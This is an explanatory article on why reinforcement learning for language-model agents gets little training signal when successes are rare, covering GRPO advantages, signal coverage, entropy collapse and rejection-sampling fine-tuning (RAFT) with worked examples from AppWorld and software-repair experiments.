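# Exploration in reinforcement learning for language-model agents when successes are rare, and what sampling-based remedies cost

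## How a language-model agent learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have applied the method to large language models at scale since about 2022, first to bring chatbots' answers closer to what people prefer, and later to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. More recently, they have used it to train language-model agents, which act through other software, for instance by running code or typing commands, and receive the result of each action before producing the next.

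Exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with finding good behaviour. It becomes the main limit on learning when the model fails almost every attempt at a task, because the algorithm then has little or nothing to reinforce. The usual remedy is to generate many more attempts and discard the uninformative ones, which takes a lot of computation and still fails if no attempt succeeds. Most published experiments train open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so their numbers may not hold for larger models.

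### One task, from prompt to reward

Many of these experiments use the AppWorld benchmark, which simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. An agent operates the apps by writing code that calls their programming interfaces (APIs). *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) describes a typical task as sending messages and transferring money to one's roommates. The average task takes 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code, according to *ProST* (2025).

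Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 of these tasks. An attempt begins with a prompt containing the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and a piece of Python code. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output, such as a list of contacts or an error message. The model reads this output along with the earlier text and writes its next piece of code. In training, an attempt could last up to 50 of these turns and 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The average attempt took about 42 turns and 11,000 tokens.

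When the agent stops or reaches its length limit, automatic tests check the final state of the simulated apps, for example whether each roommate received the right amount. The agent can reach the right state by any route. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that pays three roommates and forgets the fourth scores the same as one whose code never ran. A reward given only at the end of an attempt is called an outcome reward. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the record of it is called a trajectory. The success rate, written p, is the probability that one rollout of the current model solves a given task.

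Software repair works the same way. The agent receives a bug report from a real code repository, works through a command shell, and submits a patch, which passes or fails the project's own tests. Pu and colleagues also ran this task, with a 9-billion-parameter model and up to 80 turns per attempt. Their only change to the scoring was to give −0.2 to attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, while patches that failed the tests received 0.

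An attempt can score zero because the server running the simulated apps crashed partway through, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Pu and colleagues drop such attempts before computing anything from the scores. Their runs stalled at around 47% of tasks solved before they stabilised their servers, and comparable recipes reached 73 to 74% afterwards. They could not tell how much of the rise came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer attempts, but the total rise is as large as the effect of most algorithmic changes in this field.

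### The objective and the policy gradient

The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the rollouts the model might produce. When each reward is either 0 or 1, this is the success rate averaged over the training tasks.

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ. The policy gradient is the direction of adjustment that increases the expected reward fastest. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, write it out for agents that act over many turns. With a single score per rollout, their formula simplifies to:

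∇J(θ) = E[ A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

Here J(θ) is the expected reward, yₜ is the t-th token the model wrote, and hₜ is everything before that token, including the environment's replies. ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) is the change in parameters that would make the token more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the rollout scored than the model's average on that task. A positive advantage makes every token in the rollout more likely, a negative one makes every token less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. E is the average over rollouts sampled from the model.

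Every step in a rollout shares one value of A, so when nine sensible steps are followed by a blunder, all ten become less likely. Pu and colleagues use the environment's replies only as context and exclude them from the update, because the model did not write them. The formula contains no correct answer. Supervised training makes a solution supplied to the model more probable, but the policy gradient can only raise the probability of something the model has already produced.

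### Exploration means sampling

A language model explores because its output is partly random. At each step it computes a score for every token, and a sampling rule converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature. If one token scores 2 points higher than another, the model picks it about 7 times as often at temperature 1 and about 28 times as often at temperature 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the top token, and repeated attempts at the same task come out practically the same. Pu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes temperature sampling as the most basic form of exploration for language models and notes that it does not steer the search towards anything in particular.

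Sampling from a pretrained language model varies behaviour that is already mostly reasonable, whereas the untrained agent in the textbook picture begins by acting at random. Random moves will eventually get a robot out of a small maze, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and random choices would almost never produce a valid line of Python, let alone fifty lines that pay the right people. Pretraining removes most of that search because the model already writes working syntax, reads API documentation before calling an API, and looks up a roommate's contact details before sending money.

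In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a quantity called coverage. It is the probability that the best policy gives to a response, divided by the probability that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives to it. If the best policy would nearly always write a certain solution and the base model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the coverage coefficient is about 1,000. Informally, it is the number of samples needed before a high reward appears by chance. For a simplified class of models, they prove that no sampling algorithm can use substantially fewer samples than this, unless the training objective keeps the policy so close to the base model that there is little to find. They describe the standard training methods as passive exploration, because these methods include no mechanism for seeking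 novelty and find successes only by chance.

### GRPO step by step

To compute an advantage, the algorithm needs an estimate of how well the model usually does on the task. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network to predict this. For language models that network is typically as large as the model itself, so it doubles the memory requirement. But a language model can attempt the same prompt as often as one likes, and the other attempts can supply the average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) relies on this, and Yang and colleagues find that methods of its kind have become the default. One training step goes as follows:

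1. Sample n rollouts of the same task from the current model. These form a group of size n.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage of each rollout: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model with the policy gradient, using Aᵢ for every token the model wrote in rollout i, and limit the size of the change by clipping (explained below).

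In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 successes, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success receives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure receives −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In general, with k successes among n rollouts, a success receives √((n−k)/k) and a failure receives −√(k/(n−k)). With 6 successes among the 8, the values would be +0.58 and −1.73, because the rarer outcome always carries more weight per rollout. If all 8 fail, a case the next section covers, every score equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update.

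The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other attempts at the same prompt. Pu and colleagues sampled 32 attempts for each of the 90 tasks in a batch, so a single update required 2,880 rollouts.

A method closely related to GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example of 2 successes in 8, each success gets +0.86 and each failure gets −0.29. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this leave-one-out method on AppWorld.

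### Keeping the update under control

Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current model, and off-policy when the text comes from another model, a person or an earlier version of the model. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so many recipes use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the batch. The boundary is a little loose in practice, and Yang and colleagues still count GRPO as on-policy when it makes a few updates per batch.

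Clipping limits the effect of the mismatch between the current model and the model that sampled the rollouts. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the current model by its probability when the rollout was sampled. A token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token in a failed rollout stops once it falls below 1 − ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and several universities, shows that the upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In a successful rollout, a token sampled at probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token sampled at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so its increase is never clipped. One batch can therefore add very little probability to unlikely tokens, and new behaviour would have to come from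 those tokens.

With exactly one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Pu and colleagues trained this way and logged no clipped tokens in 90 training steps. When they split each batch into two successive updates, the share of test tasks solved fell from 79.5% to 62.1%. This result favors strict on-policy training, but they don't attribute the drop to stale data alone. That seems right, because the split also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, and they ran each version only once.

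Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Reinforcement tends to lower entropy because it makes successful patterns more probable. In early runs described in *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical, which made those groups little more useful than a single attempt.

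One effect of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is to counter this narrowing. It subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference, usually the base model. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Pu and colleagues keep a very light one because they revisit the same 90 tasks at every step. In their run without it, entropy ended at 0.038 and the validation score was 81.6%, compared with 0.217 and 87.3% in the main run. *DAPO* used 17,000 mathematics problems, so each choice may be right for its setting.

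### Pass@k, and what makes a task hard

Pass@k, which some papers call best@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts solves a task. For a task with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1−p)^k. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved an average of 32.4% of AppWorld's standard test tasks per run over four runs, and solved 58.9% of them at least once. If every task had a success rate of 32.4%, four attempts would have solved about 79% of them. The actual figure is lower because the model solves some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never. The average success rate doesn't show which tasks the model rarely solves, and those matter most for exploration.

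From here on, a hard task is one with a low success rate for a particular model at a particular budget of tokens and turns. It need not be hard for people. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding the user's most common taxi route and booking a ride along it. Human annotators completed every task, while the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 52%.

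The step limit accounted for much of the difficulty. In 51% of their failures, the five commercial models had used all 50 permitted steps. On tasks that required working out the user's habits, Opus 4.6 had solved 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50, so most of those tasks would have seemed out of reach in a 30-step test. More steps do not always help, though. About half of the failures of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the one open model tested, were loops in which it repeated the same action. The interface also matters. Without a machine-readable description of the screen, Opus 4.6 solved only 9% of the habit tasks in 50 steps.

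A success rate of zero can result from a faulty task that no model could complete, as well as from a weak model. Of the 175 tasks that Jang and colleagues first drafted, 44 needed corrections, some because they required flights that did not exist.

Results on AppWorld depend on the budget in the same way. When Pu and colleagues doubled the turn limit to 100 and nearly doubled the token limit, the untrained model's average rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. The longer runs also used a lower temperature, so the budget may not explain the whole rise. They kept the smaller budget for training and raised it only at test time, because every extra turn lengthens all 32 rollouts in a group. Training budgets are usually a compromise like this, and some tasks that seem unsolvable during training only need more turns or tokens than the budget allows.

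## Why repeated sampling yields no signal on hard tasks

When every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is 0. GRPO implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update, whatever the learning rate. The same happens when every rollout succeeds.

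The model's weights may still move a little. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, the penalty stays active on these groups, as *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) points out, but it provides no information about the task. A group of failures can also produce a gradient if different kinds of failure receive different scores. Pu and colleagues penalised crashes in their software-repair runs, so a group with no successes could still push the model towards submitting some kind of patch. With rewards of strictly 1 or 0, the reward produces a gradient only in an informative group, meaning one with at least one success and one failure.

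### Signal coverage

Suppose each rollout of a task succeeds independently with probability p. All n rollouts succeed with probability p^n, and all n fail with probability (1−p)^n. Whatever remains is the probability of an informative group, which Pu and colleagues call signal coverage:

signal coverage = 1 − p^n − (1−p)^n

| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
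| 0.5 | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |

At a success rate of 5%, a group of 8 is uninformative about two times in three, while a group of 32 is informative four times in five. For very small p, coverage is roughly n times p, so doubling the group roughly doubles the chance of a signal. That is little help at p = 0.001, where it takes about 63 groups of 16, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one informative group on average. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 95% of the time has the same coverage as one it solves 5% of the time. (It can also guide the choice of n, which a later section covers.)

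*AMDKernelVault* (2026) applies the formula to agents that write code for graphics processors. With a success rate of 6% and groups of 8, about 61% of groups would give no gradient. This figure is calculated from the formula, not counted from training logs.

The formula takes the success rate of a single task, and using an average over many tasks overstates coverage. Suppose 100 tasks have an average success rate of 5%, and the model samples each one 32 times. If it solves every task 5% of the time, about 81 of the 100 groups will be informative. If it solves ten tasks half the time and the other ninety never, the average is the same, but at most ten groups can be informative, however many samples each contains. Real task sets lie somewhere between these cases, and Qwen3-14B's uneven results on AppWorld suggest that the second case is a real concern.

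### Long tasks have low success rates

The simplest model of an agent's success on a long task multiplies its chances of getting each step right. If every step works with probability 0.9 and one bad step ruins the attempt, a 10-step task succeeds 35% of the time, but a 50-step task succeeds only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 0.8 per step, a 50-step task succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. For the 50-step task, a group of 32 attempts would then be informative about 15% of the time at 0.9 per step and 0.05% of the time at 0.8. Small improvements per step also compound, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the 50-step success rate from 0.5% to 7.7%. The section on easier tasks covers a theorem that relates the length of a task to the strength of its training signal.

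This model overstates the harm done by a single mistake. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B took an average of 83.7 turns on software-repair tasks. Before any reinforcement learning, it solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs. If attempts there were about as long and every turn had to go right, Qwen would need a success rate of about 99.2% per turn to reach 53%. More likely, it makes many more mistakes than this and repairs most of them. An agent that mistypes a command, for example, sees an error message and can try again, so it loses only one turn.

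Failed attempts are often partly correct. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, find that the model can complete many of them correctly if it restarts from a suitable point partway through. Sampling from the beginning rarely reaches that point again, because the probability of reaching a particular late state shrinks with every step before it.

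This model also overestimates the chance of success because it treats mistakes as random in each rollout, when language models often repeat the same ones. A language model that misunderstands an API will probably misunderstand it in nearly every attempt. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures that contained only two kinds of mistake. Five rollouts ran out of tokens, four of them without calling the code interpreter they needed. The other three used the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on a program with the same kind of error. A ninth rollout would probably have failed in one of these two ways. The rollouts are still independent samples, so the coverage formula holds, but repeated mistakes like these make p far lower than the number of steps would suggest.

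Guo and colleagues attribute the weak returns from larger groups to the same repetition. When they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, raising n from 8 to 64 improved accuracy from 64.1% to 66.2%, with most of the gain reached by n = 16. This is limited evidence about hard tasks, because the trained model solved about two thirds of the test problems and many of the extra rollouts were probably repeated successes.

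### A lone success makes a noisy update

Hard tasks occasionally produce an informative group, which usually contains just one success. Setting k = 1 in the formula for GRPO advantages gives that success an advantage of √(n−1) and each failure −1/√(n−1). These are +2.65 and −0.38 for n = 8, and +5.57 and −0.18 for n = 32. The advantages sum to zero, so the success's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of all the failures combined.

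At p = 0.05 and n = 8, the task gives no gradient in two steps out of three, and 83% of its informative groups contain a single success. The update depends heavily on whether one rollout happened to succeed. That rollout may include dozens of turns, some of them pointless or wrong, but every token in it receives the same advantage of +2.65. With n = 32, only 40% of the informative groups have a single success. However, when the loss averages over the group, each rollout has less weight in a larger group. A single success then contributes 5.57/32, or 0.17, compared with 2.65/8, or 0.33, at n = 8.

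Dividing by the standard deviation makes the spike larger. The leave-one-out method, which skips this step, gives a lone success an advantage of 1 at any group size. But it doesn't make successes more frequent, so the signal remains intermittent.

Pu and colleagues suggest that this noise explains why earlier projects on AppWorld, which used groups of 8 or fewer, found that the hardest tasks hurt training and dropped them. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would compare small-group runs with and without the hardest tasks, and they removed those tasks only at n = 32.

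### Why suppressing failures is a poor guide

Training also makes the tokens in an informative group's failures less likely. Next-token probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one token raises the total probability of the others. Suppose that at a critical step the model gives 90% to one wrong API call, 0.1% to the right call and 9.9% to various other wrong calls. If training cuts the first to 80% and the rest grow in proportion, the right call rises to only 0.2%, while the other wrong calls rise to 19.8% and so receive almost all of the freed probability.

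Shi and colleagues argue that when failures dominate a group, probability spreads across the vocabulary, entropy rises, and the model starts to lose behaviour that used to work. In their GRPO run on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, reward stalled at around 0.4 and the size of the gradient spiked at about step 190. These results fit their account but don't show that failures were the cause. The number of failures can't be the whole explanation, because the positive and negative advantages in each group sum to zero. The failures would also have to reinforce one another, which could happen if they repeat the same tokens while the only success takes an unusual path.

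*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports some evidence for a related mechanism in agents trained on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts overlapped heavily, so an update that made a failure less likely could also make similar successes less likely. During training, the probability of correct attempts did fall, and entropy rose sharply. With an added loss term that pushes the two sets of representations apart, a Llama model that had collapsed to a 0% success rate under GRPO reached almost 80%.

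Higher entropy made the agent behave more randomly, but much of the extra variety brought it no closer to a success. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at different points in training and found more repeated sentences, and more choices of product attributes that did not exist on the page, when entropy was high. This phase passed as attempts became more varied and overlapped less. Correct attempts became more likely again, and the cycle then restarted.

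In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) rewarded entropy while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it could not solve. Entropy grew out of control, and the share of problems solved stayed close to that under ordinary training.

Suppressing failures can still be useful. *e3* (2025) includes a proof that, in a simplified setting, penalising a likely wrong choice raises entropy and moves probability towards rarer choices, including the right one. In the example above, the right API call became twice as likely. This helps when the right choice is one of a few alternatives that the model might soon sample, but much less when it remains very rare. Over a long task, spreading probability this way can also disturb steps that the model was already getting right.

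Entropy can also fall. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 software bugs. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The recipe had no KL penalty or entropy term, so groups in which every attempt failed could not have caused this. The few groups with differing rewards must have caused it, so a sparse and noisy signal can do a lot of damage.

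### How common uninformative groups are

Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, the problem set from *DAPO*, with 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model produced at least one correct answer for fewer than half of the problems. The rest would have given all-fail groups even at n = 32.

Verma reports a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task at all. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with 8 attempts per problem. About 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48.

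Tool-calling agents have a similar share of wasted groups, for partly different reasons. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of prompts gave a useful signal, both for a 3-billion-parameter model making single calls and for a 4-billion-parameter model working over several turns. They had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from the single-call data. Much of the remaining waste came from prompts that every rollout solved, and one of their two remedies was to skip these for an epoch or two.

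A group in which every attempt succeeds wastes computation, but the model already knows how to do the task. When every attempt fails, the model has found nothing to learn from, which is why *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats all-fail groups as the central case.

The mix of groups also changes during training. In the main AppWorld run of Pu and colleagues, with 32 rollouts per task, all-fail groups disappeared within about 10 steps. All-success groups then replaced them as the average training reward rose above 0.99, and the hardest tasks remained informative the longest. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate phone apps, with low-variation groups clustering near a perfect score late in training.

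The usual training curves can hide a lack of signal. An average reward of 0.5 could mean that the model solves every task half the time, which is ideal for learning, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, which gives no gradient. Loss and accuracy can look stable even when updates have become ineffective, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). Verma recommends logging the shares of all-fail and all-success groups separately. A high share of all-fail groups means the tasks are too hard for the current model, and a high share of all-success groups means they are too easy.

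### Rare success and no success

When every rollout in a group fails, the rewards are the same whether the model solves the task once in 50 attempts or would not solve it in a million. Sampling will find a success on the first task in about 1/p rollouts, where p is the success rate per attempt, but it will find none on the second within the developer's budget.

In the main AppWorld run, each task received 32 rollouts in each of 90 steps, or 2,880 in total. If p stayed at 0.05, those rollouts would include about 144 successes. At 0.001 they would include about three, and at one in 70,000 there would be only a 4% chance of seeing any, so for training that rate is effectively zero. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to most sequences of tokens, so p is seldom exactly zero unless the task is faulty or the budget is too short.

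The success rate p also changes during training. One early success can raise it, which makes the next informative group more likely, and training on other tasks can raise it too. A hard task may therefore become learnable without any change to the method, but developers can't count on this.

A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the model failed 112 agent tasks in all four initial trials. Each of these tasks then got 16 rollouts in the first round of training, and 70 of them produced an informative group. A success rate of about 6% per rollout would explain this, and at that rate the model would fail a task four times in a row 78% of the time. Some tasks may also have become easier as the model trained.

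Qu and colleagues used a much stricter test, calling a problem hard only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts with up to 32,000 tokens each. A problem with a 1% success rate would still count as hard 28% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of these problems. Hou and colleagues found something similar for software repair with an 8-billion-parameter model, where GRPO led to later success on 8.1% of the tasks that failed at first. Both figures come from small models, and a stronger base model would succeed at least occasionally on some of these tasks.

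Sometimes repeated sampling yields no signal only because of a setting, such as the token limit. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so none could score as correct no matter how many were sampled. A limit of 1,024 cut off only about 3% of answers, and the model went on to reach almost the maximum reward.

When successes are rare, developers can sample more, filter the results or direct attempts towards the tasks where they are most likely to help, but this takes more compute as the success probability p falls. When no attempt succeeds, they have to make the task easier, give credit for partial progress, start from a known solution or repair a failed attempt.

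## Training only on the successes: RAFT and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use rare successes is to collect them, throw the failures away and train the model to imitate what remains. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning, also known as RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe one round of it in three steps:

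1. Sample n responses to each prompt in a batch, usually from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep the highest-scoring ones. With pass-or-fail rewards, these are the successes.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, then repeat with the updated model.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised training. If D is the set of kept responses, it maximises

J(θ) = Σ log π(y | x), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D,

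where x is the prompt and y is the response. For an agent, y is everything the model wrote over the whole rollout. On the first update after sampling, this is the policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. A success counts the same whether the other attempts at its task failed or not.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) designed *RAFT* to bring chatbots' answers closer to what people prefer. They sampled K answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons of answers), and trained on the best one. Every prompt therefore supplied one training example, even if its best answer was poor, whereas with pass-or-fail rewards a prompt that the model never solves supplies none. They presented RAFT as a simpler alternative to PPO, which typically holds four models in memory at once. RAFT can sample, score and train separately,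 with one model loaded at a time.

Xiong and colleagues trace this approach to a 2017 paper by Anthony, Tian and Barber on expert iteration, in which a slow tree search finds good moves in a board game and a network learns to imitate them. Language models use repeated sampling instead of the search. *STaR* (2022) applied a similar loop to reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem and trains on the reasoning that reaches the right answer. If it gets a problem wrong, it sees the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there. STaR takes a single response per problem and retrains from the original model in each round, whereas RAFT samples several and continues from the current model. STaR also needs some initial successes, and GPT-2 could not start improving even on arithmetic.

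### RAFT++

Xiong and colleagues introduced RAFT++, a variant that adds GRPO's safeguard for using one batch for several updates. For each token in a kept response, RAFT++ maximises min(s, 1 + ε) instead of the log-probability, where s is the probability ratio that GRPO clips. A token that has become less likely since sampling therefore has less weight in the update, and the upper limit works as it does in GRPO.

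When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio s without clipping it at an upper limit, the model did worse than with plain RAFT, probably because a few tokens with very large ratios dominated some updates.

### What each success costs

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the expected number of rollouts per success is 1/p, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about three times as many, or 59 and 2,995 rollouts respectively. An average AppWorld attempt uses 11,000 tokens, so one success at p = 0.001 would take about 11 million tokens on average, nearly all of them in rollouts that RAFT discards.

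The hardest tasks use most of the rollouts. Suppose a developer wants one success from each of ten tasks, nine with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001. The nine take about 18 rollouts in total, and the last takes about 1,000.

*Marathoner* (2026), which describes an agent for very long tasks, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs and produced 40,820 trajectories that passed every test. If it attempted each task once per program, that is 159,000 rollouts, or 3.9 per success. That is few rollouts per success, but it is an average for a strong model and doesn't show how many tasks produced no success. The trajectories were then used to fine-tune another model, so the training was off-policy.

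### Easy tasks fill the training set

RAFT gives every kept response the same weight, so a task's influence grows with the number of times the model solves it. With 32 rollouts per task, a task with a 90% success rate supplies about 29 examples, while one with a 5% success rate supplies one or two. GRPO corrects for this. The positive advantages in a group add up to √(k(n−k)), where k is the number of successes and n is the number of rollouts. For n = 32, this total is 5.57 whether the model solves the task once or 31 times, and zero if it solves the task all 32 times. In these three cases, the total weights in RAFT are 1, 31 and 32.

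Problems in real datasets vary enough in difficulty for this to matter. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the problems in DeepMath, a mathematics collection, and almost always failed about 18%. *DART-Math* (2024) examined an existing dataset built by rejection sampling from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. MATH has more problems at the hardest level than at any other, but over half of them were missing from the sampled dataset, and the rest accounted for only 10.5% of its responses. With enough attempts, however, the DeepSeekMath models solved more than 99% of a 500-problem test set, so more sampling would probably have produced correct responses to the missing problems.

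A simple remedy is to limit how many successes any one task can contribute. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such a cap in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, where they trained a software-repair model on its own successes from 30 attempts per task. A cap balances the data across the tasks the model has solved, but tasks it has never solved still contribute no examples.

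Which model produces the successes also matters. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. They then sampled six attempts per task from the fine-tuned model and trained on the successful ones, but found this ineffective. A model's own successes mostly repeat what it can already do and rarely include the new methods that a stronger model could show it.

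Successful trajectories can contain wasted steps, which RAFT also reinforces. *EvoCUA* (2026), a project on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, used a second model to find redundant steps and exclude them from training. Failed trajectories also contain good steps, which RAFT discards. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these steps are useful for training agents to repair software. Excluding failed trajectories raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs solved by 2.4 percentage points. Keeping the failures but training only on the steps that a critic model judged sound raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%. The difference is modest, and the second approach also requires running a critic over every step.

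### RAFT against GRPO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt and 1,024 prompts per round. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
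| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on successful responses. The differences among the top three methods on Qwen are too small to rank them.

Reinforce, the plain policy gradient, used a score of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure as the advantage in these experiments, without comparing responses within the group. If all four responses to a prompt failed, each received −1, and the update made all four less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. GRPO gives the same four responses an advantage of zero.

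To find out why GRPO does better than Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one piece at a time on the Llama model. Dropping the prompts with only wrong responses gave a large improvement. Dropping the prompts with only correct responses did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts. Reinforce-Rej is Reinforce with both kinds of prompt removed, a form of filtering that the next section covers.

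All-wrong prompts do harm only because failures are scored as −1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, because its effects cancel out over enough samples, but four samples are too few for that. The update then makes whatever the model wrote less likely, including any sound steps, and a hard prompt usually has no successful sample to counter this. If failures scored 0, all-wrong prompts would contribute nothing, and the first update on each batch would be the same as RAFT's.

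One of the other variants doesn't fully fit the explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, but this change alone didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Removing prompts may also change the size of each update by changing how many responses the loss averages over, and this could account for part of the gain. The ablation is good evidence that all-wrong prompts hurt plain Reinforce, but weaker evidence that they account for the whole difference between Reinforce and GRPO.

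### A fast start, then a plateau

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed around round 100, and ended up slightly behind. Its entropy also fell much faster on both models. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, since a model that keeps writing the same solution has few chances to find a better one. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model kept entropy steadier and improved late training, which supports their explanation.

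Training on successes alone can narrow a model. Suppose a model solves a task every time, using method A in half of its attempts and method B in the other half. In a batch of four, it happens to use A three times. RAFT reinforces A three times and B once, so the next batch will probably contain more of A. Over many rounds, this drift can eliminate B, although B works just as well. GRPO gives all four successes an advantage of zero, so it doesn't change the balance between A and B on this task. The model can still drift under GRPO on tasks where only some attempts succeed.

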